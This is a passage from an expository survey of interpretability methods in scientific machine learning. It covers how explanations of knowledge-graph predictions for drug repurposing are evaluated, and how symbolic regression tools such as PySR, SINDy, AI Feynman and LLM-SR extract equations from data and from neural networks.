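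Rules that nobody rated individually are a bigger concern. Experts rated samples of 500 rules, and Lv and colleagues gave the rest the average scores. The 5,534 rules with very low confidence all got 0.005, and the 75,027 rules that AnyBURL hadn't found got 0.069. A system that found an excellent but unusual path would therefore get almost no credit for it. This could favour AnyBURL, since the rules it found determined which ones people rated.

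To check these shortcuts, the researchers sampled 300 paths from each system, had three annotators rate each path, and kept those on which at least two agreed. The global scores differed from BIMR's by 1.8 points on average. But AMIE+ scored 5.9 points lower when people rated its own paths, and fell from second place to seventh among the 14 systems and variants. MINERVA scored 5.5 points higher. A sample of 300 has a margin of error of roughly four points, so chance probably doesn't explain these two gaps. AnyBURL came first both times, but its lead over RuleGuider shrank from 7.4 points to 5.8. BIMR is accurate enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but not to rank systems a few points apart.

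### Why confidence is a poor substitute

Human ratings are expensive, while a rule miner automatically assigns a confidence to every rule it finds, so Lv and colleagues tried four more versions of the benchmark that used mined confidence. They sorted rules into the same three levels by confidence, with cut-offs chosen to match a set of human labels, and gave 0 to any rule the miner hadn't found. The resulting scores differed from those based on direct ratings by 11.8 to 18.5 points on average. MINERVA scored 25.3 when people rated its paths, but 0.4 with AMIE+'s rules.

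Part of the problem is that missing rules score zero, and path-walking agents often take routes that a miner doesn't list. But even a complete list wouldn't solve it, because a rule based on a coincidence can have high confidence. AnyBURL's results are good evidence of this, because it chooses paths by confidence and those paths scored 38.4 on average, even though the graph contained paths that scored 63.4.

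In *Knowledge graph embeddings in the biomedical domain*, AnyBURL learned the rule that a drug associated with tachycardia (a fast heartbeat) is also associated with hypotension (low blood pressure). The rule held in 150 of 238 cases, which gives it a confidence of 63%. A pharmacologist can learn from it how often the two go together, but not whether one leads to the other or they have a common cause.

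Confidence can still help a system find better paths. When people rated the paths directly, all three versions of RuleGuider scored 1 to 5 points higher than the matching versions of MultiHop.

### Putting rules into words

Lv and colleagues could choose readable relation names, but many knowledge graphs don't have them. A relation in Freebase may be called `/american_football/player_rushing_statistics/team`, and some versions of the graph join two such names into one. *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025) tested whether language models can turn rules with names like this, mined by AMIE, into clear sentences. Three annotators with experience of formal logic rated the sentences from 1 to 5 for correctness (whether a sentence contained every part of the rule in the right logical order) and clarity (whether it was easy to understand).

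The models had most trouble working out what type of thing each variable stood for. On 100 rules from two large versions of Freebase, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 3.94 for correctness with a simple prompt, 4.21 when the prompt gave the variables' types, and 4.28 when it also asked for step-by-step reasoning. With that last prompt, GPT-4o mini scored 4.45 for correctness, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.67 for correctness and 4.70 for clarity. Gemini turned one rule into "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range." These are small or older models, and current ones would probably do better.

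If a graph doesn't list types, the model can infer them from examples. Gemini still scored 4.53 this way, but it made some rules too narrow. In one case, all its examples were about tennis, so it described a rule about athletes as a rule about tennis players. A reader couldn't notice this error from the description alone.

A language model could describe the path through Los Angeles perfectly, and the path would still be a bad reason. The annotators therefore rated separately how logical the rules were, and the 100 rules averaged 2.58 out of 3. That is much better than BIMR's ratings would suggest, but the two results aren't comparable, because Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li chose the rules that covered the largest share of the known facts for their conclusion, while BIMR's ratings included every rule above a very low threshold. Gemini occasionally noted that a rule was probably flawed, which could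 be more useful to a reader than a smoother sentence.

To avoid paying annotators for every new rule, the researchers also used Gemini to rate correctness. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ones, so they mostly agreed about which sentences were better. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on the ratings themselves and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.59. This is high enough to use Gemini to pick out sentences for a person to check, but too low for it to replace the person. Gemini also rated some sentences it had written itself. The researchers' earlier test found no sign of bias towards its own sentences, though GPT-4o mini did show such a bias.

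They then used sentences that had passed this process to train Zephyr, a small open model that a hospital could run without sending data elsewhere. On a biomedical graph, training raised Zephyr's ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the reference sentences, from 0.02 to 0.78. Since Gemini wrote most of the references, this mainly shows that Zephyr learned to write like Gemini. Nobody tested whether the sentences helped the intended readers, doctors and other non-experts, understand the rules.

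### Explanations for embedding models

An embedding model has no rule or path of its own, so its explanations have to come from a separate tool. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, sort these explanations into three kinds:

- A necessary explanation is a set of training triples whose removal makes the prediction rank lower after retraining.
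- A sufficient explanation is a set of triples that would support the prediction without the rest of the graph.
- A latent explanation is a set of plausible triples missing from the graph whose addition would change the prediction's rank.

They want researchers to judge each explanation by both its length and its effect. Suppose removing one triple moves a prediction from rank 1 to rank 16, and removing two others moves it to rank 31. The longer explanation has more effect but is harder to read, so neither is simply better. Many papers report only the effect, which favours tools that return longer explanations.

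Lonardi and colleagues tested four tools on 50 predictions that the embedding model ComplEx had ranked first. They removed the triples that each tool identified as necessary and retrained the model.

| Tool | Triples removed | Average drop in rank | Predictions still ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 on average | 0.58 | 72% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 80% |
| Kelpie, limited to one triple | 1 | 0.28 | 78% |
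| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 96% |

Even with Kelpie's longer explanations, 36 of the 50 predictions still ranked first without the facts that supposedly explained them. The model may have used those facts but been able to make the same prediction from others, just as a network can recognise a bedroom by its pillow when the bed is gone. But a user told that the model made a prediction because of four facts would expect the prediction to change without them.

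Sufficient explanations are harder to test, because an embedding model can't learn useful vectors from a handful of triples. Kelpie instead copies the triples to other entities and checks whether the same prediction becomes more likely for them. This can leave out part of an explanation. For example, a good reason for placing Paris in Europe is that Paris is in Île-de-France, which is in France, which is in Europe. Kelpie considers only triples that mention Paris, so it would return just the first step.

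These tests measure an explanation's effect on the model, whereas BIMR measures its appeal to people. Ma and colleagues measured both for KGExplainer, on a dataset of family relationships. They showed people 20 predicted links, each with explanations from four tools, and asked which best explained why the model had made the prediction. KGExplainer's explanations received 65 of the 78 votes. Yet when the network that imitates the embedding model was given only those explanations, it recovered just over a third of the top-ranked predictions at best. Some of the loss may come from the imitation, but the voters couldn't know what the model had used. They could only choose the explanation that made the most sense to them, based on what they already knew about families.

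### Experts on drugs and diseases

Few people can judge a path from a drug through a gene to a disease, so researchers have asked experts to do it. Much of this work uses Hetionet, a graph of about 47,000 entities and 2.25 million triples that covers drugs, genes, diseases and symptoms. The aim is drug repurposing, or finding new uses for existing drugs.

BIMR's practice of scoring rules instead of paths would be risky here. Stork, Tiddi and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Drug Repurposing in Context via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, discuss the pattern "the drug binds to a gene that is associated with the disease". Although this sounds like a mechanism, whether a particular path makes sense depends on the gene, because the average disease in Hetionet has about 94 associated genes and many of the links are only statistical. *An experimentally validated approach to automated biological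 evidence generation in drug discovery* describes the same difficulty in earlier work, where general rules looked relevant but experts had to check individual chains by hand.

To address this, that paper automatically filters AnyBURL's chains using a list of genes and pathways that specialists consider important for the disease. This saves the experts a lot of reading, but it also selects the evidence for plausibility after the prediction has been made. If the filter removes the rule that ranked a drug first, the expert sees good reasons for the prediction but not the system's main reason.

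Stork and colleagues instead changed what the agent learns by giving it an extra reward for paths through genes and processes linked to the disease's symptoms. The paths became significantly more coherent by this measure, but the change didn't affect how interpretable domain experts found them.

Other researchers compare paths with known mechanisms. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) introduces REx, an agent that gets a higher reward for paths through more informative entities. Eight of its path types fully matched known mechanisms. *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks* proposes DrugMechDB, a database of such mechanisms, as an objective standard. A shared standard makes systems easier to compare, but a correct path would score lower if nobody had discovered its mechanism yet. A match also doesn't show that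 the system used the mechanism to make its prediction.

Experts also disagree about what they want from an explanation. Nunes, Guerreiro and Pesquita (2026), in *Agentic Personas for Adaptive Scientific Explanations with Knowledge Graphs*, asked 11 biomedical experts to rate explanations from MINERVA, REx and two related systems for relevance, completeness and validity. They grouped the experts' 15 written responses by similarity, which produced one group of 13 and one of two. The larger group wanted hard evidence of a mechanism and distrusted coincidental side effects. This counts against REx, whose paths in Hetionet rely heavily on side effects.

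Nunes and colleagues had a language model write a profile of each group and used the profiles to reward the agent during training. In a second study, 22 people with biomedical backgrounds consistently preferred the explanations tailored to their profile over REx's. The tailored paths may not fully explain this preference, because a language model also described each path in words and used the profile when describing the tailored ones. One of the two profiles is also based on only two responses, yet a short questionnaire assigned 12 of the 22 participants to it.

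*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) tested both faithfulness and usefulness. The system, TxGNN, is a graph neural network with a tool that scores how much each link in the graph matters to its predictions. Keeping only the links that scored above 0.5, about 15% of them, barely changed its accuracy (from 0.890 to 0.886, where 1 is perfect). Removing those links instead lowered accuracy to 0.628. This is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than a match with textbook mechanisms. However, 15% of this graph is more than a million links, and a doctor sees only a few of them in a path. So the test shows that the scores are informative overall, but not that the displayed path was enough for a particular prediction.

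Twelve clinicians and scientists then judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions. With explanations, their accuracy improved by 46% and their confidence by 49%, and they took longer to decide. The improvement in accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). Twelve of the 16 predictions were correct, so a participant who accepted them all would be right 12 times, 50% more than the roughly eight expected from guessing. The explanations may therefore have improved accuracy just by making participants more willing to accept predictions. To rule this out, the researchers would need to report separately how often the explanations helped people reject the four wrong predictions.

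## How equations are extracted from data and neural networks

Unlike a path from a drug to a disease, which supports one prediction, a scientific equation covers every case of a certain kind. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, gives Kepler's third law as an early example. Kepler found this relation between the size of a planet's orbit and the time the planet takes to complete it by looking for patterns in thirty years of another astronomer's observations, and it later helped Newton find the law of gravitation. Symbolic regression automates the search for such relations in data.

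Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a formula whose form is fixed in advance, while symbolic regression also searches for the form. *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (Makke and Chawla, 2023) compares three models of the electric force between two charged particles. A weighted sum of the charges and the distance is easy to read but wrong. A neural network could be accurate but unreadable. Symbolic regression should ideally return kq₁q₂/r², which is both accurate and readable. Makke and Chawla count a model as interpretable if a person can trace the relation between input and output succinctly. By this definition, a short equation is interpretable even if no one has yet tried to learn anything from it.

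### Searching for a formula

The software stores each formula as a tree, with variables and constants at the tips and operations where branches join. Newton's formula G·m₁·m₂/r² has five tips (G, m₁, m₂, r and the exponent 2) and four operations (two multiplications, a division and a power), for nine nodes in total. PySR, Cranmer's open-source program, uses the number of nodes as its default measure of complexity. Users can change this measure, because a function familiar to particle physicists may be hard for someone who studies fluids to interpret.

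PySR then imitates natural selection:

1. It creates 40 populations of 1,000 small random formulas.
2. It draws 12 formulas from a population and usually picks the one with the lowest error, after a correction that penalises levels of complexity that are already common.
3. It copies the winner and changes the copy, for example by replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign or inserting a new node. Occasionally it swaps branches between two winners instead.
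4. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population, which helps to stop the search from settling on one form too early.
5. After many such changes, PySR simplifies the formulas and adjusts their constants to fit the data.

It delays the simplification because a useless formula can be one change away from a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x is always zero, but changing one x to y gives x·x − x·y.

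The software can't judge a form such as a·sin(bx) until it has values for a and b, and a poor choice of b can make the right form fit badly. In *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) refitted formulas that searches had discarded. Nearly a quarter, and in extreme cases nearly two-thirds, would have beaten the formula the search preferred. Their remedy solves exactly for constants like a, which only multiply a term, and tries several starting values that give very different curves for the others. It improved PySR and three other systems. A scientist shouldn't take a formula's absence from the results as evidence against it, since the search may have tried it with the wrong constants.

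PySR returns the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity, and someone still has to choose among them. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, print such a list for simulated particles that attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r. The formulas describe a signal related to the pull of one particle on another. The second particle has mass m₂ and lies at a distance r, made up of a horizontal distance Δx and a vertical distance Δy. These are some of the entries:

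| Formula | Complexity | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| −34.8Δx/r² | 8 | 31.17 |
| −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 10 | 7.93 |
| (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 12 | 6.96 |
| (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 14 | 2.48 |
| (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 16 | 0.47 |
| (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 |
| (4.53m₂Δy − 1.53Δx − 15.0m₂Δx)/r² − 0.209 | 22 | 0.38 |

Plotted against complexity, the error falls steeply and then levels off. The researchers choose the formula with the largest value of

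$$-\frac{\Delta \log(\text{error})}{\Delta\, \text{complexity}}$$

where Δ is the change from the next simpler formula on the list. Going from complexity 14 to 16 gives 0.84, the highest value, and the formula at 16 has the right form. (It contains r² for a 1/r force because Δx/r and Δy/r give the direction.) The longer formulas add terms that reduce the error very little and have no physical counterpart in the simulation.

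The choice isn't always so clear. For a 1/r² force, the same calculation gives 0.44 for −142m₂Δy/r³ and 0.42 for a longer formula that also contains Δx and has about a ninth of the error. A scientist who saw only the higher-scoring formula would miss the horizontal part of the signal, so it's worth reading the whole list of formulas.

### Choosing from a fixed list of terms

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) avoids the random search. In *Discovering governing equations from data*, Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) assume that the law is a sum of a few terms from a list the user writes in advance. Only the coefficients are then unknown, and most of them should be zero.

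One of their test cases has a single variable. The logistic map is a simple model of a population, with x as the population's size relative to an upper limit. With a growth parameter of 2.5, next year's value is

$$x_{k+1} = 2.5\,x_k - 2.5\,x_k^2$$

Suppose the user doesn't know this and lists 1, x, x² and x³ as candidates. Ordinary least squares on noisy data might give

$$x_{k+1} = 0.02 + 2.41\,x_k - 2.32\,x_k^2 - 0.09\,x_k^3$$

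SINDy sets a coefficient to zero if its absolute value is below a chosen cut-off. A cut-off of 0.1 removes the constant and the cubic term. SINDy then refits the other two coefficients, which brings them closer to 2.5 and −2.5, and repeats both steps until no more terms drop out. Brunton and colleagues recovered the correct form of the equation from noisy data at ten values of the growth parameter.

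This is fast, but SINDy can't find a term that isn't on the list. If the true law contains sin(x) and the list has only powers of x, SINDy can only find an approximation such as x − x³/6. Adding more functions to the list can also prevent it from finding the exact formula. Makke and Chawla generated 20 points from x + x² + x³ and fitted them by least squares. With a list of powers up to x⁹, they recovered the formula exactly. When they added sine, cosine, tangent, exponential and sigmoid functions, they got only an approximation.

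The data also limit what SINDy can identify. Brunton and colleagues applied it to a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, where vortices peel off in a regular cycle. The equations of fluid motion have quadratic nonlinear terms, but the flow's behaviour looked cubic, and researchers had taken about 30 years to explain why. SINDy found a model with quadratic terms, similar to the one that had resolved the question. But when Brunton's team left out the data from before the flow settled into its cycle, SINDy returned a cubic model.

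Both models are readable, and both fit the settled flow. Once the flow settles, a third variable, z, stays equal to x² + y², so the quadratic term xz and the cubic expression x(x² + y²) are always equal. More data from the settled flow couldn't show which model is right, just as more pairs of digits couldn't rule out the swapped reading in the XOR task. Brunton and colleagues could tell because they already knew the correct model.

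### Using a network to divide the problem

Neither PySR's search nor SINDy needs a neural network. In *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019), a network helps to break a hard formula into easier ones. *A framework for learning symbolic turbulence models from indirect observation data* (2025) illustrates the method with the heat that escapes through the wall of a pipe:

$$Q = \frac{2\pi\kappa L\,(T_1 - T_2)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

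L is the pipe's length, T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures inside and outside, r₁ and r₂ are the inner and outer radii, and κ is a constant. The software starts with a table of measurements but not the formula.

To test whether Q depends on the two temperatures only through their difference, the software needs to check whether Q stays the same when both rise by ten degrees. The table is unlikely to contain two rows that differ in exactly that way, so the software trains a network on the table and uses it to estimate Q at any point. If the estimate doesn't change, the software replaces the two temperatures with their difference. After a similar test, it replaces the two radii with their ratio, which leaves three variables instead of five.

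Next, it checks whether the formula is a product of parts with no variables in common. For two variables u and v with fixed reference values u₀ and v₀, this is true if changing u from its reference value multiplies the result by the same factor whatever v is:

$$\frac{f(u, v)}{f(u_0, v)} = \frac{f(u, v_0)}{f(u_0, v_0)}$$

The software checks this at every data point, allowing for the network's error. In this example, the length and temperature difference separate from the ratio of the radii. The software fits a polynomial to the first part and tries short formulas for the second part until it finds the logarithm.

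Udrescu and Tegmark tested AI Feynman on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. They counted an answer as correct only if its difference from the true formula simplified to zero. AI Feynman found all 100, compared with 71 for Eureqa, the leading commercial program at the time. On 20 harder equations, AI Feynman found 90% and Eureqa 15%.

According to the paper's list of methods, fewer than ten of the 100 equations needed a step that used the network. Analyzing physical units, fitting polynomials and trying short formulas was enough for the rest. One equation that needed the network was Newton's law of gravitation with the positions of both bodies given as coordinates, which has nine variables. It also needed a million data points and tolerated noise of only about one part in 100,000, far less than most real measurements contain.

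If the network is inaccurate, the software may miss a symmetry or split the problem wrongly, but the user can still compare the finished formula with the data. The intermediate findings can also be informative. An engineer would learn that only the temperature difference matters, even if the search for the rest of the formula failed.

### Formulas for what a network has learned

Cranmer and colleagues use symbolic regression to find equations that describe parts of a trained network. They train a graph network on simulated particles. One part of the network takes a pair of particles as input and outputs a list of numbers, called a "message". The network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second part uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration. Physicists do the same calculation by adding up the forces on a particle and dividing by its mass, but the training data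 doesn't label any forces.

An ordinary version of this network uses messages of 100 numbers and can spread information across them in any way. The researchers tried three ways to compress the messages. The first limits each message to as many numbers as the simulation has dimensions, two or three. The second keeps all 100 numbers but penalises their size (an L₁ penalty), which pushes most of them close to zero. The third treats messages as random quantities and penalises the information they carry (a KL penalty).

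There is a mathematical reason to expect forces to appear. If the network predicts accelerations perfectly for any number of particles, adding two messages must have the same effect as adding two forces. If a message also has no more components than a force, it must be a linear transformation of the force, such as a rotated or stretched copy. This is why the coefficients of Δx and Δy in the formulas above differ.

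The researchers compared the messages with the true forces for four kinds of force, each in two and three dimensions, and then tried to recover each force law by symbolic regression. An R² of 1 means the true force accounts for all the variation in the messages.

| Messages | Match with true forces (R²) | Force laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers | 0.00–0.04 | 0 of 8 |
| Two or three numbers | 0.95–1.00 | 8 of 8 |
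| 100 numbers, L₁ penalty | 0.98–1.00, but 0.00 for charged particles | 6 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, KL penalty | 0.19–0.88 | 4 of 8 |

The uncompressed network predicted about as well as the two best ones. For springs in two dimensions, its error was 0.047, compared with 0.046 for the shortest messages and 0.045 with the L₁ penalty. Nobody could have told from its accuracy that its messages would be unreadable, which was also true of the module networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested. Here, though, compressing the messages made them readable with almost no loss of accuracy.

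The shortest messages gave the best recovery, but the designer has to know the right number of dimensions, which the L₁ penalty doesn't require. The KL results are less certain because the paper counts the spring force in three dimensions as recovered but also gives a failed formula for it that omits distance. The researchers used PySR for the count and Eureqa for the printed formulas, so the outcome may depend on the software.

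This is good evidence that the method can uncover what a network has learned, because the researchers knew the true forces and could check the formulas against them. When they ran Eureqa on the particle data without a network, it found only meaningless formulas that fitted badly. A network makes the search smaller by separating the problem into parts. If each of two parts has a billion possible formulas, searching them together means considering a billion times a billion combinations, while searching them separately means considering only two billion formulas.

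### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos. Using a simulation with 215,854 of them, they trained a network to predict how much denser than average the matter at a halo is, based on the halo and its neighbours. With the L₁ penalty, only one of the 100 numbers in each message carried information. Symbolic regression on the network's two parts gave

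$$\hat{\delta}_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\, r_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

where δ̂ᵢ is the predicted excess density, M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the C's are constants. After the researchers refitted the constants, the formula had a mean error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

They say the formula "makes physical sense" because nearby and heavy halos count for more. They call other parts of it less clear and leave interpreting those parts to a later study. Their evidence that the formula is interpretable is therefore their own reading of it.

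The fitted constants change that reading somewhat, because the exponent C₇ is about 20, which makes the formula work much like a cut-off. A halo 20% inside a certain radius gets 99% of its full weight, and one 20% outside gets about 2%. A reader who looked only at the symbols would probably picture a gradual decline with distance. The hand-designed formula also adds up the mass within a radius, which its designers fixed at 20 units. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fitting the radius to the data, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of the new form.

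The researchers also tested how well the formula works on unfamiliar data. They removed the densest 20% of halos, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula from it. The new formula had the same form as the first.

| | Error on the halos used for training | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network's error more than doubled on the densest halos, while the formula's rose by 10%. The formula was less accurate than the network on the training halos, so it doesn't describe the network perfectly. That seems to have helped, because the formula left out details that didn't carry over to denser halos.

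The advantage is large, but it comes from one simulation and one way of dividing the data. The errors in the first column are also for halos that the network had trained on, so some of the increase in its error could be ordinary overfitting, which would also have appeared on new halos of familiar density. Testing the network on such halos would show how much of the gap is due to the unusual density.

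### Language models that write equations and programs

PySR does not take into account what its variables mean. In *LLM-SR* (2024), Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues give a language model a description of the problem and its variables and ask it for an equation, written as a short Python program with placeholders for the constants. An ordinary fitting procedure then fills in the constants, and the best programs go back into the prompt as examples for the next round. The researchers tested the system on oscillators, bacterial growth and the stretching of an aluminium alloy, and report better accuracy than earlier methods, especially outside the range of the training data.

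The interpretability claim depends on the form of the result. A program for bacterial growth can have separate, named terms for temperature and acidity, which makes it easier to follow than a string of unnamed symbols. But the language model chose the names, and the fitting procedure tests only how well the program's output matches the data. A term called "temperature effect" could improve the fit by making up for an error in another term. The language model may also have seen the equation in its training text, so in tests that use famous formulas, it may recall the answer instead of deriving it from the data.

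*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that applies a similar loop to mathematics. A language model writes programs that build a mathematical object, and a separate program scores the object. One task, the cap set problem, was to find the largest set of points in a grid with three values per coordinate such that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, when the largest known had 496. Anyone can check the set with a computer.

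The program was more useful to mathematicians than a list of the 512 points, which would have shown that a larger set exists but little about why. In the code for a related construction with 12 coordinates, the researchers saw that the coordinates fell into four groups of three and that the solution stayed the same when they rotated the coordinates within a group. They then restricted the search to solutions with this kind of symmetry and improved a long-studied lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202. This is better evidence of interpretability than readable code alone, since people used what they noticed in the code to get a new result. However, these people were the system's developers and their collaborators, and nobody measured how often such programs are uninformative.

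AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can modify much longer programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most and improved on several. One problem was to make a Nikodym set as small as possible. This is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set.

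Tao published a new construction of such sets later that year. He credits AlphaEvolve and Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, with inspiring the initial ideas, but the final proofs are entirely his own, so verifying them doesn't require trusting either system. For a related problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, the team had Deep Think prove that one of AlphaEvolve's constructions works. AlphaProof then translated the proof into a form that a proof checker could verify.

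### Checking a formula against theory

A formula that fits measurements may do so by coincidence, but deriving it from accepted theory gives a further reason to believe it. In AI-Descartes, which Cornelio, Dash and colleagues described in 2023, symbolic regression proposes several formulas, and an automated theorem prover tries to derive each one from axioms that the user supplies. If the prover can't derive a formula, the system measures how far its predictions are from those of a formula that does follow from the axioms.

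The researchers tested the method on Kepler's third law, Einstein's formula for the slowing of moving clocks and Langmuir's theory of how gases stick to surfaces. With few data points, several formulas can have similar errors, and background theory helps to choose between them. Because these laws were already known, the tests show that the method can recover a known law when it is given the relevant axioms.

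AI-Hilbert, a 2024 system from an overlapping team, searches for the formula and its derivation together. It requires the axioms and the law to be polynomials. A simplified version of Kepler's law shows what the user gets. Suppose a light planet of mass m moves in a circle of radius r around a star of mass M, turning at a rate ω. There are two axioms:

$$F r^2 - GMm = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad m\omega^2 r - F = 0$$

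The first is Newton's law of gravitation and the second gives the force needed to keep the planet on its circle. Multiplying the second by r² and adding the first gives

$$r^2\,(m\omega^2 r - F) + (F r^2 - GMm) = m\,(\omega^2 r^3 - GM)$$

Both brackets on the left are zero, so the right side is zero too. Since the planet's mass is not zero, ω²r³ = GM, which is Kepler's third law for circular orbits. The multipliers, r² and 1, are a certificate that anyone can check by expanding the brackets. They also show which axioms the proof used, because an axiom with a multiplier of zero was not needed.

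AI-Hilbert also recovered the law for the flow of a liquid through a pipe and the formula for the power that two orbiting bodies lose as gravitational waves. For a formula with such a certificate, a scientist can say which assumptions it depends on and what would follow if one were wrong. The dark-matter formula has no such derivation. It is supported by its fit to one simulation and by its developers' view that it makes sense. A system that accepts only derivable formulas would reject it, along with any correct law that contradicts current theory. AI-Descartes and AI-Hilbert therefore weigh theory against data, so they can keep a formula that conflicts with the axioms if the measurements support it strongly enough.

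## Whether a discovered equation explains anything

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that a short equation is not necessarily interpretable. Their example is Kepler, whom developers of equation-finding software like to cite because he found short formulas in someone else's data. Kepler did not know why his laws held, and he lacked even the modern concept of gravitational force. Rowan and Doostan consider the laws interpretable only from about 70 years later, when Newton derived them from his mechanics and the inverse-square law of gravity.

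### Sparsity and mechanism

Rowan and Doostan examined what 16 papers on equation discovery meant by "interpretable". The sample includes the papers that introduced SINDy and AI Feynman, and Cranmer's paper on PySR. Few of the papers define the word, so Rowan and Doostan often had to infer its meaning from context. They found three meanings: sparsity (the formula is compact and made of familiar functions), transparency (a reader can easily see how the formula behaves over a wide range of inputs), and mechanism (the terms have a known physical meaning). All 16 papers relied on sparsity, eight of them also on transparency, and only two on mechanism.

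One of their thought experiments concerns a beam fixed at one end. An engineer pushes on the free end with a force F, measures the displacement u, and gets a formula from the software. With made-up constants, it could be

$$u = 2F - 0.1F^2$$

The first term is ordinary elastic bending, and the second makes the beam stiffer as it bends further. By this formula, the displacement peaks at F = 10 and returns to zero at F = 20, so doubling the load would straighten the beam. An engineer would see at once that the formula can't hold for loads that large. But she recognises both terms only because she already knows the mechanics, so she learns little from the formula. If F were instead the hours a student spends preparing for a test and u the score relative to the average, the formula would be just as short, but nobody could say what its terms stood for, or whether the decline after ten hours was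 real.

Rowan and Doostan also compare two longer equations. One, from an earlier paper, gives the energy stored in an elastic material when it deforms. It fills a whole line with nested logarithms and exponentials and has 11 fitted constants, so nobody could picture its behaviour by looking at it. A specialist still knows what it is, because stored energy has a fixed place in the theory of materials. The other is an imaginary result for the concentration c of a substance in a moving fluid:

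$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t} = D\,\frac{\partial^2 c}{\partial x^2} - v\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial x} + k\,c - q\,c\left|\frac{\partial c}{\partial x}\right|$$

The D term describes the substance spreading out, the v term describes the flow carrying it along, and the k term describes a chemical reaction. The equation's last term is just as simple but matches no known process. Rowan and Doostan argue against having the software reject it as unphysical, because a scientist who accepts only familiar terms has ruled out discovering anything.

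They therefore call a learned model interpretable if someone can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical part of a model that someone can derive. The model's length doesn't matter. Which principles count as basic depends on the field, since an engineer takes thermodynamics as given and a statistical physicist derives it. They accept the odd consequence that a newly discovered basic principle can't be interpretable, because there is nothing deeper to derive it from.

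The second half of the definition is so broad that Rowan and Doostan would call the stored-energy function interpretable even if a large neural network computed it, because its role in the theory is clear. An engineer would then know what the network is for but couldn't tell by reading it what energy it assigns to a given deformation. Similarly, users of the module networks could tell from the name "find" what a module was for, but not what it had learned.

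### What a short formula makes possible

The best reply to Rowan and Doostan is that a person can analyze and check a short formula much more easily than a network. The engineer can differentiate the beam formula by hand, get 2 − 0.2F, and see that displacement stops increasing at F = 10. Software can differentiate a network too, but only at the forces she thinks to try. She can also check that the formula's units match, that zero force gives zero displacement, and that the 2 agrees with the stiffness that theory predicts for small loads. These checks don't explain why the beam behaves as it does, but any of them could expose a wrong formula.

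Rowan and Doostan concede that a sparse equation "leaves the door open for future interpretation", because somebody may later derive it from a theory. They think anyone is unlikely to derive the formula for a neural network. Kepler's laws helped Newton in this way, since deriving them was an important test of his theory. Rowan and Doostan doubt that sparsity has much value for relations that scientists measure rather than derive, such as how a particular rubber stretches. That seems too strong, because the engineer's checks on units, limits and slopes work equally well on a measured relation.

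Despite their different definitions, the two sides agree that a short formula gives people something to check, and that checking it requires knowledge from outside the formula.

### Different formulas for the same data

A formula that passes every check may still be one of several that fit the data. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.0003, so no one could tell them apart from a few hundred measurements with errors of about 0.01. At x = 3, sin x is about 0.14 and x − x³/6 is −1.5.

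The two formulas can also describe different physical systems. The force that pulls a pendulum back is proportional to the sine of its angle, while a spring that softens as it stretches could follow the cubic formula. A search that favours short formulas would probably return sin x for both, because it is shorter. It would fit both sets of data extremely well, even though it is the wrong formula for the spring.

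*From Data to Theory* (2026) reports a case from materials science in which two AI agents, one running on GPT-4 and the other on GPT-5, had to obtain a known equation and fit it to data. The GPT-4 agent's version lacked a small correction term, but its fit statistics were indistinguishable from those of the complete equation. A researcher who saw only the statistics would have had no reason to look for the missing term.

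Test data can have the same weakness. Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, examined the physics problems that Udrescu and Tegmark had compiled from Feynman's lectures. The data treated the speed of light as a variable with values between 1 and 5. Matsubara and colleagues point out that nobody can distinguish special relativity's rule for converting between moving observers from the older rule it replaced if the data cover too narrow a range. At 300 metres per second, for example, the factor separating the two rules differs from 1 by about one part in two trillion.

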